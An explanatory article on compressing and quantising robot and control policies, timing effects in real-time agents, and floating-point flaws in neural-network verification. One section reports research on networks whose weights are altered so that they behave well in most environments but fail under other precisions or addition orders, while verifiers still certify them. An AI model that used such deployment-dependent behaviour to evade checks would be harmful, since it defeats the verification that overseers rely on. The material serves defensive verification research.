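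Designers can also build a light policy without a teacher. *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* (2026) builds one from a network that already estimates depth and 3D shape from camera images. It reports that the policy runs inference 55 times faster than current large robot models, with equal or better success rates. The developers ran these tests themselves, but the results suggest that some of the computation in large models isn't necessary for handling objects.

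### Storing a model in fewer bits

Quantisation keeps the network's structure and stores its numbers with fewer bits. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, divides a group of weights by a common scale and rounds the results to whole numbers. With 4 bits, the whole numbers can run from −7 to 7:

scale = largest absolute weight / 7
code = round(weight / scale)
stored weight = scale × code

Here is a group of four weights with a scale of 0.70 / 7 = 0.10:

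| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.70 | −0.31 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Code | 7 | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| Stored weight | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

If the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and −1, the original weights give 0.70 − 0.62 + 0.12 − 0.12 = 0.08. The stored weights give 0.70 − 0.60 + 0 − 0.10 = 0. Each weight is off by at most 0.04, but the output falls to zero because the large terms nearly cancel. With 8 bits, the steps between storable values would be about 18 times smaller.

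One unusually large weight can make the other weights in its group less precise. If the first weight were 7.0, the scale would be 1.0 and the other three weights would all round to zero. Practical formats therefore use small groups, each with its own scale. A 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit each, so a "4-bit" model uses 4.5 bits per weight.

The robot model π0.5 has 3.36 billion parameters, which take up 6.7 GB at 16 bits each. Developers usually leave its action expert, the 0.43 billion parameters that generate the actions, at 16 bits (0.86 GB). Storing the other 2.93 billion at 4.5 bits each takes 1.65 GB, which reduces the total to about 2.5 GB.

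More elaborate methods use sample inputs to reduce the damage from rounding. AWQ rescales the most influential weights before it rounds them, and GPTQ adjusts the weights it hasn't rounded yet to offset earlier rounding errors. Some newer methods for robot models are meant to protect the weights that affect actions most.

### Why a small average error can still cause failure

Engineers often check a compressed policy by running it on recorded observations and measuring how far its actions differ from the original's. This open-loop test doesn't show what happens when errors build up.

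Suppose a policy holds a peg over a hole and removes a tenth of the remaining position error x in each step, while rounding adds an action error e:

x′ = 0.9x + e

If e is always +0.1 mm, the peg settles 1 mm from the centre. If e alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 mm, the peg stays within about 0.05 mm of the centre. The average size of the action error is the same in both cases, but with a clearance of 0.5 mm, the peg goes in only when e alternates.

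*LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026) compared several quantisation methods on four vision-language-action models in more than 180,000 simulated episodes. Versions of π0.5 quantised with round-to-nearest, AWQ and GPTQ had action errors ranging from 0.2% to 3.6%, but their success rates were the same. ActQuant, a method designed for robot models, had an action error of 3.3% at 4 bits, slightly less than AWQ. But on LIBERO-plus, which changes the camera angle, lighting, instructions and other conditions in the LIBERO tasks, ActQuant's success rate fell by 2.3 percentage points, while AWQ's barely fell.

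An average can also hide a single disastrous input. In one AWQ run, a number inside the model exceeded the largest value its 16-bit format could hold. The server crashed, and 68 of the 500 episodes in that group of tasks counted as failures. This overflow had not shown up with the recorded observations.

The LIBERO-plus results suggest another reason why action error predicts success so poorly. On mild changes, nearly all the compressed versions of π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 stayed within about two percentage points of the originals. On the hardest changes, GR00T's success rate fell from 56.2% to 43.8% after compression with QuantVLA, another method for robot models. Bukhari and colleagues think a small error matters most when the policy is already unsure what to do, which is rare in ordinary LIBERO tasks.

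### A compressed collision-avoidance system

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, shows the risk of checking a compressed policy one decision at a time. Its designers modelled encounters between two aircraft as a Markov decision process and computed a very large table of advisories. For an early prototype, researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table, and together the networks were a thousandth of its size. This is a form of distillation with the table as the teacher.

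Once a second, the system uses the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft to choose one of five advisories: do nothing, or turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Many researchers have proved properties of a single output, for example, that the system commands a turn if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. These proofs don't show that the turn will prevent a collision.

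Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole encounter. They rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings (but not the networks' weights) to a grid, which left a finite number of cases. They then worked backwards from every state in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, to see whether the networks' advisories could have led there. When they found such a path, they replayed it with the original networks and without rounding.

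The researchers found real failures within about a minute, even though they assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. In one case the aircraft was moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the collision. The measured angle to the intruder had just jumped from −180 to +180 degrees, which are the same direction but very different inputs to a network.

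Random testing could easily have missed some of these failures. Bak and Tran simulated encounters between aircraft at equal altitude and found an average of about 17 near-collisions per 1.5 million simulations. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, so most batches of that size contained none. In 150 million simulations with different starting altitudes, no failure involved an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

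When the protected aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the grid version of the system is safe in all 3.7 million cases. Checking them took 32 minutes. The proof does not extend to the original networks, because they receive unrounded inputs.

It is unclear how many of these failures came from the compression, because Bak and Tran didn't run the same search on the original table. In one failure, a slow aircraft turned as soon as the intruder came within the system's range of about 60,000 feet but couldn't get out of the way in time, so a perfect copy of the table might fail there too.

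### What quantised robot models gain

Bukhari and colleagues measured success, speed and memory for the same versions of π0.5 on an H100 data-centre processor:

| Version of π0.5 | LIBERO success | LIBERO-plus success | Time per action chunk | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 96.5% | 86.6% | 66.8 ms | 7.0 GiB |
| 8-bit, round-to-nearest | 96.7% | 87.7% | 71.0 ms | 4.6 GiB |
| 4-bit, round-to-nearest | 96.9% | 86.9% | 83.1 ms | 3.2 GiB |
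| 4-bit, AWQ | 97.0% | 86.5% | 74.9 ms | 3.4 GiB |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 97.1% | 86.4% | 74.1 ms | 3.4 GiB |
| 16-bit, ActQuant's software | 97.0% | 82.9% | 84.9 ms | 6.7 GiB |
| 3-bit, ActQuant | 94.5% | 77.6% | 117 ms | 3.2 GiB |

The 4-bit versions needed less than half the memory of the original and succeeded as often, but all of them were slower. Simple rounding did as well as the methods that use sample inputs.

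Quantisation saves time only if the processor spends most of its time fetching weights from memory. Fetching a 16-bit weight moves two bytes, and using it on n pieces of input (tokens) takes 2n operations, so the work is about n operations per byte. An H100 GPU can do roughly 214 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Smaller weights therefore save time when n is below about 214, but with more tokens arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and converting 4-bit weights back into ordinary numbers adds to it.

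In π0.5's standard software, the part that processes the images and instruction handles 968 tokens at once, so its speed is limited by arithmetic. The action expert handles only 10 tokens at a time and is limited by memory. It takes 63% of the time on the graphics processor, but developers leave it at 16 bits. The layers they do quantise take 11 ms of a 130.5 ms run, so eliminating that time entirely would only shorten the run to 119.5 ms, a 9% speed-up.

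Counting operations can mislead designers about how long each part of a policy takes to run. Agouzoul found that SmolVLA spends about 90% of its computation on images and instructions, but when *vla.cpp* (2026) timed the model on a consumer graphics card, the part that produces actions took nearly half the time.

Better software helped much more than quantisation did. Compilation, which combines many small operations into fewer large ones, reduced the 16-bit π0.5's run time from 124 to 32 ms on the H100.

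On smaller hardware, 4-bit models can save memory without running faster. On a Jetson AGX Thor, the kind of computer a robot might carry, 4-bit versions of π0.5 cut peak memory from 7.2 to about 3.4 GiB. They succeeded on 85.7% to 86.5% of 252 LIBERO-plus tasks, compared with 87.3% for the 16-bit model, a difference within the margin of error. But every 4-bit model that Bukhari and colleagues timed on the Thor was 13% to 93% slower than its 16-bit original. On an L4, a smaller data-centre card, the best software made 4-bit models 4% to 14% faster.

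*vla.cpp* reports a similarly small speedup for a newer GR00T model on an RTX 3060, an older consumer card. The 4-bit version was 8% faster and succeeded in 190 of 200 trials, compared with 196 for the 16-bit version.

Very weak computers can gain far more. *Lite VLA* (2025) ran a robot model on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap hobby computer. Switching from 32-bit numbers to 4-bit weights cut the time for one run from about 18 minutes to about 2, which is still far too slow for most control tasks. The developers had to keep the model's projection head at full precision because quantising it made the output unstable.

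Success rates fall quickly below 4 bits. In tests of OpenVLA-OFT, another large robot model, *AGQ* (2026) measured a success rate of 96.9% at 16 bits, 96.1% with AWQ at 4 bits and 91.5% at 3 bits. At an average of 2.5 bits, the paper's own method reached 63.5% to 70.5%, while assigning the bits at random gave 8.2%.

These success rates don't include the effect of latency, because the simulator pauses while the model runs. Bukhari and colleagues ran the 4-bit AWQ weights with two programs, which took 75 ms and 453 ms per run but scored 97.0% and 97.2%. At 50 Hz, those times are delays of 3 and 22 control periods, and Agouzoul's tests suggest that the slower program would do much worse if the environment kept moving while the model ran.

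Measuring latency on the robot's own computer isn't enough if the success rate comes from a separate test. *EdgeVLN* (2026), for example, measured a compressed navigation model's success in simulation, then timed it on a small Jetson computer by replaying 89 recorded images while the robot stood still. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report memory and 95th-percentile latency (the time that 95% of runs stay under) alongside success. That would at least show whether a model fits its control period, though their own latency data are still incomplete.

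### Judging a program on its own machine

A designer can't use the implementability gap to choose between a fast policy and a slow one, because the gap is only the difference between a policy's own scores in ideal conditions and on the robot. A policy that scores 0.95 in ideal conditions and 0.80 on the robot has a gap of 0.15. One that scores 0.70 in both has no gap but is the worse choice because it performs worse on the robot.

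In 1995, Russell and Subramanian proposed a standard for this choice, called bounded optimality. The traditional ideal is the best possible function f from observations to actions:

f* = argmax_f V(f, E)

where V is the average score in environment E. A bounded-optimal program is instead the best program l that machine M can run:

l* = argmax_l V(Agent(l, M), E)

Agent(l, M) is the behaviour produced when machine M runs program l, including any delays. The first definition may select behaviour that no program on M could produce in time. The second selects only from behaviour that M can produce, so a crude rule that answers in time can beat a perfect calculation that finishes too late.

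Finding the best program is usually impractical, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard. A program meets it if, when run on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well on hard enough problems as the best program does on the original machine.

The flipping signal from the first worked example shows when a weaker, faster model wins. Let q now be the chance that the model misreads the signal, and d the number of steps it takes to answer. The chance of a correct answer is still (1 + (1 − 2q)(1 − 2p)ᵈ)/2, where p is the chance that the signal flips in each step. Suppose a fast model misreads 15% of signals and takes one step, while a slow model misreads 2% and takes four:

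| Chance of a flip per step | Fast model is right | Slow model is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.3% | 94.3% |
| 5% | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| 10% | 78.0% | 69.7% |

The fast model wins when

(1 − 2q_fast) / (1 − 2q_slow) > (1 − 2p)^(d_slow − d_fast)

The left side is the fast model's advantage over a coin toss as a fraction of the slow model's, here 73%. The right side is the fraction of the slow model's advantage that remains after the extra delay. A fast model that is no better than guessing can never outperform the slow one, however quickly the world changes.

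A program can also adjust how long it computes to suit the situation. An anytime algorithm always has an answer ready and tends to improve it the longer it runs. Monte Carlo tree search can work this way because it can stop after any number of simulated games and return the best move found so far.

Some algorithms need to know their time limit in advance. An engineer can turn one into an anytime algorithm by running it repeatedly with doubling limits, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 ms, and keeping the last finished answer. If the interruption comes just before the 8 ms run ends, almost 15 ms have passed and the answer comes from the 4 ms run. Provided that longer runs never give worse answers, the answer is always at least as good as one from a single run given a quarter of the elapsed time.

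The program still has to decide when to stop computing. In the signal example with p = 0.05, each step of delay leaves 90% of the model's advantage over a coin toss, so another step of computation is worthwhile only if it raises that advantage by more than 11%.

### A racing planner that was too slow for its car

Engineers at Stellenbosch University in South Africa compared three ways of driving an F1Tenth car, a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner and a small onboard computer. None of the three involves machine learning. In *Pure Pursuit*, the car steers towards a point further along a precomputed racing line, using a single formula for the steering angle:

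δ = arctan(2xL / p²)

where x is the point's sideways offset, p is its distance and L is the length between the axles. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the car to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Model predictive contouring control (MPCC) also chooses its own line and speed as it drives.

*A critical evaluation of Pure Pursuit, MPC and MPCC* (Kong, Fisher and Evans, 2024) found that MPCC was fastest in simulation, by about three seconds a lap on average. MPC handled added noise and delay best. On the real car, Pure Pursuit did best and the other two oscillated. Kong and colleagues attributed this to computing time, since Pure Pursuit sent commands at 8.77 Hz, MPC at 5 Hz and MPCC at 3.07 Hz.

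At those rates, commands were 114, 200 and 326 ms apart. The simulated delays had only gone up to 100 ms, so the robustness tests probably didn't cover the conditions any of the three controllers had to work in.

A later study, *From Simulation to Reality* (Kellerman, 2026), points to a second cause. It reports that both MPC and MPCC at first failed to complete a lap at their target speeds, mainly because the car's position estimates were poor. The car estimated its position by matching laser scans to a map, which worked badly in a long, smooth hallway. The estimates jittered and arrived 226 ms late on average, by which time a car moving at 2 metres per second would have travelled another 45 cm.

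Kong smoothed the position estimates with a Kalman filter, which combines each measurement with a prediction from the car's motion. Kong also projected the late position forward to the present and discouraged sudden steering on straights. With these changes, the car drove smoothly under MPC at up to 2 metres per second, but MPCC still failed. The onboard computer could update MPCC's commands only three times a second, compared with 19 times for the other two methods, so even at 1 metre per second the car moved 33 cm between updates.

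MPC's recovery suggests that localisation was its main problem, although the change to the steering may also have helped. Better localisation wasn't enough for MPCC. Slow computing is the most likely remaining cause, though MPCC's more aggressive driving is another possibility. Running MPCC on a faster computer, or slowing MPC to 3 Hz, would separate the two explanations, but Kellerman reports neither test. *Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing* (2024), a survey of work with these cars, also identifies control frequency and localisation as overlooked factors.

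### When the world moves while a language model reasons

Language models can improve many answers by reasoning for longer, but in a live task the world changes in the meantime. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) gives the example of a video game in which Mario keeps running towards an enemy while the model decides whether to jump.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything-RT*, built 100 small games in which they can control the clock. In one, the player has to type a code by clicking keys that keep moving. The models see screenshots and use a mouse and keyboard. These are the pass rates for GPT-6 Astra, a leading model from OpenAI, with a very high reasoning setting:

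| How the games ran | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| At normal speed | 9% |
| Slowed down 64 times | 57% |
| Paused while the model reasoned | 75% |

The model and tasks are the same in all three rows, so the difference between 75% and 9% directly measures the implementability gap caused by timing. The remaining 25% failure rate has other causes. Leading models often take more than ten seconds to choose an action. With the game slowed 64 times, ten seconds of reasoning takes only about 0.16 seconds of game time.

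Aggarwal and Welleck also made a version of each game that doesn't require real-time action. Raising Astra's reasoning setting from low to very high improved its pass rate on those versions from 58% to 66%. On the live games, the rate rose from 8% to 9%, a difference of one game.

The size of the gap depends on the tasks. Aggarwal and Welleck designed their games so that a late action would fail, and the results above are for the hardest level. In an office task where little changes within a minute, the same delays might not matter.

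Live scores also depend on how quickly a provider's servers happen to respond. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, therefore added a "token clock", which advances the simulated world by one second for every 64 tokens (short pieces of text) the model generates. A model that reasons for 640 tokens acts ten seconds late on any server. Their 50 tasks include web tasks, such as winning an auction before it closes, and simple games. With high reasoning effort, two of the models scored as follows:

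| Clock | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Paused | 70% | 70% |
| Token clock | 30% | 34% |
| Real time | 14% | 24% |

The two models do equally well when the clock is paused, but Gemini 3.8 Flash does better in real time. Most of its lead disappears under the token clock, which suggests that the lead came from faster responses rather than shorter reasoning. But the ten-point lead is only five tasks. Both models lose more than half their successes even under the token clock, so faster servers alone wouldn't bring them back to their paused-clock performance.

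Speed also doesn't make up for a lack of ability. Jev 1.13, a model that returns structured decisions in under a second, succeeded in all three attempts on only 8% of the tasks, while the slower GPT-6 Astra did so on 36%. Human players acted every 0.87 seconds on average and succeeded in 72% of attempts at the games, compared with 31.7% for the best model. On the web tasks, they succeeded in only 7.3%, compared with 52.2% for Astra. Tang, Yang and colleagues attribute people's low score on the web tasks to the time they need to read unfamiliar rules. So whether a model counts as slow depends on which part of the task takes the time.

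When Tang, Yang and colleagues tested six models, more reasoning helped all of them with the clock paused but had mixed effects with it running. Training can teach a model to balance reasoning against time. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) compares models that learned to reason while the clock ran to models trained in environments that wait. On unfamiliar tasks, the two methods that used a running clock in training achieved 83% and 61% of the reward, averaged over several levels of time pressure. A model trained without one achieved 18%, and under the highest pressure it lost at least 97% of its reward. Part of the gap therefore comes from training, as Ramstedt and Pal found for simulated locomotion.

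### Combining fast and slow models

A system can also use two models, so that it acts in time without giving up careful reasoning. AgileThinker, the system in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025), combines a reactive agent, whose reasoning is strictly limited, with a planning agent, which can reason for longer. In the games Freeway, Snake and Overcooked, it consistently did better than either agent alone as the tasks became harder and the time shorter.

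AgileThinker's advantage seems to depend on the models it uses, and running two together evidently doesn't replace training them for real time. When *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* tested AgileThinker with a model trained in environments that wait for the model to act, the system also averaged only 18% of the reward on unfamiliar tasks. It did better than the single model under high time pressure but worse under low pressure.

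A2C2, the correction method for robot models, also pairs a fast network with a slow model. Its fast network has a narrower role than AgileThinker's reactive agent because it only adjusts an existing plan.

A slow model can also write its own fast policy. When Aggarwal and Welleck allowed GPT-6 Astra to run code during the live games, its pass rate rose from 9% to 31%. In the game with the moving keys, it wrote a script that found each key by matching its image and clicked it within 200 ms, so the slow reasoning happened once, before the clicking started. This works when the model can write the fast part of a task as a program and has time to do so. Even with code, Astra scored 44 points lower than it did with the games paused.

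## When the verified network differs from the one that runs

Bak and Tran found the original collision-avoidance system unsafe, and their proof covered a modified version that rounds its inputs to a grid. Most proofs about neural networks have a smaller mismatch of the same kind, because they assume exact arithmetic while the deployed program rounds the results of its calculations.

### A proof in one inequality

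Verifying a neural network means proving that its output has a certain property for every input in a set, which is usually too large to test one input at a time. A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. It is sound if every property it reports as proven is true, and complete if it can prove every true property.

The best-known property is robustness, which means that small changes to the input don't change the network's decision. Suppose a driving policy scores each action and takes the one with the highest score. For the current sensor reading x, "brake" scores 2.0 and "continue" scores 1.4, so the margin m(x) is 0.6. If the reading could be off by up to ε = 0.3, the policy is robust at x only if it brakes for every reading within that distance of x.

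A Lipschitz constant L can answer this, because it limits how fast the margin can change as the input changes. If L is 1.5, moving the input by 0.3 can lower the margin by at most 0.45. The margin stays at 0.15 or more, so the policy always brakes. In general, the decision is robust if

m(x) > L · ε

A verifier calculates L from the network's weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and the matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which that multiplication can stretch the distance between two inputs. ReLU, a common step between layers, replaces negative numbers with zero and never increases a distance. If the first layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 1.2, and the last layer changes the margin by at most 1.25 times the distance between its inputs, then L = 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5.

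This check takes milliseconds per input and is sound but incomplete, so it can fail even when no reading within ε would change the decision. With ε = 0.5, for example, it fails because 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 is more than 0.6. L tends to be too high because the layers rarely all stretch in the same direction. Other verifiers track the range of values each neuron can take, or search the possibilities exhaustively. These methods can be more precise but take longer.

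### Why the order of additions matters

A 32-bit floating-point number (single precision) holds 24 significant binary digits. Every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, fits exactly, but just above that the storable numbers are 2 apart. The computer therefore rounds 16,777,217 to 16,777,216, and the order of a sum can change its result:

| Calculation | Single precision | Exact arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
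| (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ | 0 | 1 |
| (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 | 1 | 1 |

With 64-bit numbers (double precision), both orders give 1, and the same problem first appears at 2⁵³.

A neuron may add up hundreds of products, and the order in which they are added can vary. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons. Processors split a sum into parts and compute them in parallel. Some software chooses between algorithms for the same layer, depending on the workload, or merges two layers to save time. ONNX, the file format in which verifiers usually receive a network, doesn't specify the order of operations.

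The resulting errors are usually tiny, but they can make a proved property false. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, a function used inside some networks:

SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

With real numbers, SoftSign never decreases as x increases. In single precision, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, but SoftSign(15.00000286) is about 0.93749994.

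### Sound in theory and sound in practice

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, separate two claims that a verifier might make. Let f(x) be the margin in real arithmetic. Let r(x) be the set of margins that the deployed program could produce, which may contain several values if the order of additions varies between runs. For a set of inputs D, the claims are:

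- In theory: f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in D.
- In practice: z ≥ 0 for every z in r(x), for every x in D that the computer can represent.

A verifier is theoretically sound if its claims are true of the network computed in exact arithmetic, but practical soundness requires them to be true of the network as deployed. Running the verifier itself in exact arithmetic doesn't guarantee practical soundness, because the deployed network still rounds.

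Many verifiers account for their own rounding by using intervals. After each addition, they round the lower end down and the upper end up. For (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴, this gives an interval from 0 to 2, which contains both the exact answer and the computed one. For (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1, nothing needs rounding, so the interval contains only 1. That interval is correct for exact arithmetic, but a deployed program that uses the first order outputs 0, which is outside it.

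Szász and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. If the environment allows every order of addition, then for some input and some order, the verifier's interval misses a possible output. More elaborate methods, such as those that track formulas instead of plain intervals, share the weakness because on simple sums they reduce to intervals, or slightly wider ones.

Intervals are sound in practice if the deployed program is deterministic and the verifier copies its order of operations, precision and rounding rules. If the order is unknown, the verifier needs the one that produces the lowest possible result. Szász and colleagues prove that neither sorting the numbers from largest to smallest nor sorting them by absolute value always finds it. They suspect that finding it is NP-hard, which would mean that no efficient method is likely to exist.

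### How researchers misled verifiers

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) had reported false robustness claims years earlier. Jia and Rinard tested MIPVerify, a verifier designed to be both sound and complete, on two small image classifiers. They left the networks unchanged and searched for images that only just passed the verifier's check, then looked for a nearby image that the deployed program classified differently.

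They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the same network, 320 cases in all, and succeeded in 82. A fast algorithm with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the successes, while plain matrix multiplication on the same graphics card accounted for eight.

Jia and Rinard reject leaving some slack as a remedy because nothing guarantees that the slack is larger than the error. For example, a network could be verified for changes of up to 0.1 and claimed to be robust only up to 0.09999, but some networks magnify rounding errors much more than others.

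Szász and colleagues went further and altered the network itself, making versions of a handwritten-digit classifier whose behaviour depended on numerical precision or the order of additions. In most environments these versions classified 98.11% of test images correctly, but in others only 0.11%. For one version running on a graphics card, processing the images one at a time instead of in batches of ten was enough to cause the drop.

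They then ran eight verifiers in ten set-ups. A verifier passed if it refused to certify any of the 100 images tested:

| What changes the network's behaviour | Set-ups that passed |
|---|---|
| Precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest version to detect | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder version | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest version | 0 of 10 |

Szász and colleagues call the four successes on the harder version lucky accidents, because they prove that these methods can't guarantee success. The hardest version's bad behaviour didn't appear in any of the eight environments they tried, which makes the failures on it less alarming. But they argue that developers can seldom list every order a complex system might use, so a verifier should cover them all.

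Someone who controls the weights can therefore make a network behave differently depending on where it is deployed. Quantisation creates a similar risk, since a network can behave normally at full precision but badly after a developer stores its weights in fewer bits. A proof about the original file doesn't cover either case.

### Does a cautious check absorb the rounding?

Lipschitz checks might avoid these problems because they usually overestimate how much the margin can change. Jia and Rinard's results give some support to this. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of 32 ordinary digit images but none of the borderline versions that MIPVerify had wrongly certified.

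Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested the idea on a Lipschitz verifier that uses exact fractions and has been formally proved correct, so any false result would have to come from rounding in the network. The three networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

False certificates did exist, but only for tiny changes to the input. In single precision, Murray found pairs of inputs that the network classified differently although the verifier had certified that it wouldn't. The inputs in each pair were about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ apart, whereas these networks are usually tested at distances of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141.

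Murray then searched at those usual distances, using real test images and allowing only ordinary 8-bit pixel values. For the three naturally trained networks, the search found no nearby image that the network classified differently from a certified test image. The rounding errors were tiny, and most images passed the check by a comfortable margin.

The result changed when Murray altered the weights to magnify the rounding errors. The altered digit classifier was 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% for the original, and the verifier still certified 9,549 of its 10,000 test images. But the search now refuted some of the certificates:

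| Network with altered weights | Certified test images refuted | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 370 | 7.9% |

These numbers are minimums, because the search can miss cases. In the altered digit classifier, the rounding errors were about a million times larger, but L was the same and the margins were nearly the same. The original check has no term for rounding, so it can't distinguish the two networks.

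### Adding rounding to the inequality

A larger L wouldn't fix the check. Rounding can shift an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the deployed program has no Lipschitz constant at all. Murray instead keeps the L of the real-valued network and subtracts a separate allowance for rounding:

m̂(x) − L · ε − (E_x + E_near) > 0

Here m̂(x) is the margin that the deployed program computes. E_x is the largest possible rounding error in the margin at x, and E_near is the largest possible at any input within ε of x. The proof needs both:

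1. The real margin at x is at least m̂(x) − E_x.
2. Moving to a nearby input lowers the real margin by at most L · ε.
3. The margin that the program computes there is lower than the real one by at most E_near.

In the braking example, subtracting L · ε leaves 0.15 of the margin. If the two allowances are 0.01 and 0.02, the remaining margin is 0.12 and the check still passes. If someone has altered the weights so that the allowances are 0.10 and 0.12, the result is −0.07 and the verifier does not certify the decision.

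Murray calculates the allowances one layer at a time. If D is the largest possible error entering a layer, the largest possible error leaving it is

D_new = α · D + β

where α is the most that the layer can magnify an existing error and β is the rounding error that the layer adds. With α = 1.2 and β = 10⁻⁶ in every layer, an error of zero at the input could grow to about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ after ten layers. The verifier also checks that no number can exceed the largest value the format can hold.

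This bound holds regardless of the order in which the program adds the products, which addresses one of Szász and colleagues' main objections. It assumes that the program rounds every operation in the standard way. Murray's tests did not use TensorFlow, a popular machine-learning library, because its single-precision software replaces extremely small numbers with zero. The theory can allow for that, but covering specialised chips and merged operations needs further work. A proof assistant has checked the main theory for left-to-right addition, but not the Python program that applies it.

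### What the repair costs

The repaired check rejected every false certificate from the earlier experiments, and it certified nothing at the usual distances on the altered networks. It also certifies fewer inputs on ordinary networks, because some decisions that passed the original check now fail:

| Task | Original check | With rounding allowance | With allowance and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
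| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS, particle-physics data | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 handwritten characters | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 handwritten characters | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The measurements in the last column come from running the network in double precision before deployment. The difference between the two runs shows the network's actual rounding error at x, which is often far less than the worst case. Double precision also has rounding error, but its bound is small enough to add without much loss.

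CIFAR-10 lost the most because its images have many more pixel values, so their total size is large compared with the change that the check has to tolerate. On average, the allowance for rounding was about 9% larger than L · ε. The network's size doesn't explain the loss, because the 62-character classifier has the same architecture but lost only about one percentage point.

The check takes 2 to 16 ms per input on a laptop. Computing L and the other constants takes a few seconds to about three minutes per network. For the CIFAR-10 network, it takes under 20 seconds, compared with tens of hours using exact fractions.

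GPUPoly, an older verifier that also allows for rounding, lost far more of its results in Murray's comparison. When Murray made it account for only part of the single-precision rounding error, it kept 99.6% of its real-arithmetic results on MNIST but only 1.3% to 70% on the other four image tasks. Murray's method kept at least 98.3% on four tasks and 76.6% on CIFAR-10. GPUPoly adds an error term to each product it analyses, and these terms build up quickly in wide, deep networks.

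Neither method certified anything at 16 bits. In a sum of 1,000 products, the worst-case error is about 0.006% of the products' total size in single precision but 63% in the 16-bit format Murray tested. This is a serious limit for robotics because π0.5 and similar models normally store their weights in 16 bits. Murray's largest networks are also tiny compared with those models.

### Other ways to verify the program that runs

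**Software verification** checks the program's source code, including its number formats and the order of its operations, which is in principle what an engineer wants. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 small C programs, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answer for most programs by construction or exhaustive testing, and gave each verifier 15 minutes per program.

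On average, the tools gave correct answers for 11% of programs and wrong ones for 3%, and reached no conclusion on the rest. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but it also reported 121 problems that didn't exist. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. PeSCo made the more dangerous mistake of declaring ten unsafe programs safe.

The tools solved 42% of the single-layer programs but fewer than 10% of the programs in any category of whole networks. One category contains 296 programs based on learned policies for tasks such as balancing a pole, flying in formation and docking a spacecraft. CBMC solved 80 of them and the other seven tools solved none. Software verification therefore isn't yet practical for most learned policies, even small ones.

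Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the ordering problem by replacing floating-point numbers with scaled whole numbers, which add up to the same result in any order as long as the total doesn't grow too large for the format. Szász and colleagues mention it as a way to make verification sound in practice, because its rounding error has a known limit.

Jia and Rinard suggest a related method that still allows some floating-point error. If every weight and every value entering a layer is a multiple of 0.1, the exact sum of their products is a multiple of 0.01. As long as the program's error is below 0.005, rounding its result to the nearest 0.01 gives the exact answer.

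The 4-bit robot models in the previous section don't get this benefit, because their software converts the weights back to floating-point numbers before calculating. Cordeiro and colleagues note that mainstream verifiers represent real numbers, so researchers use other types of solver to verify networks that use whole numbers throughout.

**Enumerating the inputs** is the simplest approach when a network has only a few of them. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, applied it to networks of the kind used in ACAS Xu. Before each calculation, the system rounds the distance, the two angles and the two speeds to the nearest values on a grid:

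32 distances × 41 angles × 41 headings × 4 speeds × 4 speeds = 860,672 inputs

The verifier runs the network on every rounded input and checks the outputs. This took 0.38 seconds for a small network and 0.87 seconds for a larger one on a single processor core. One property involved only 60 of the inputs, so checking it took 2 ms, while ReluVal, a conventional verifier, needed 171 seconds for the larger network. Rounding the inputs during operation adds about 2% to the running time.

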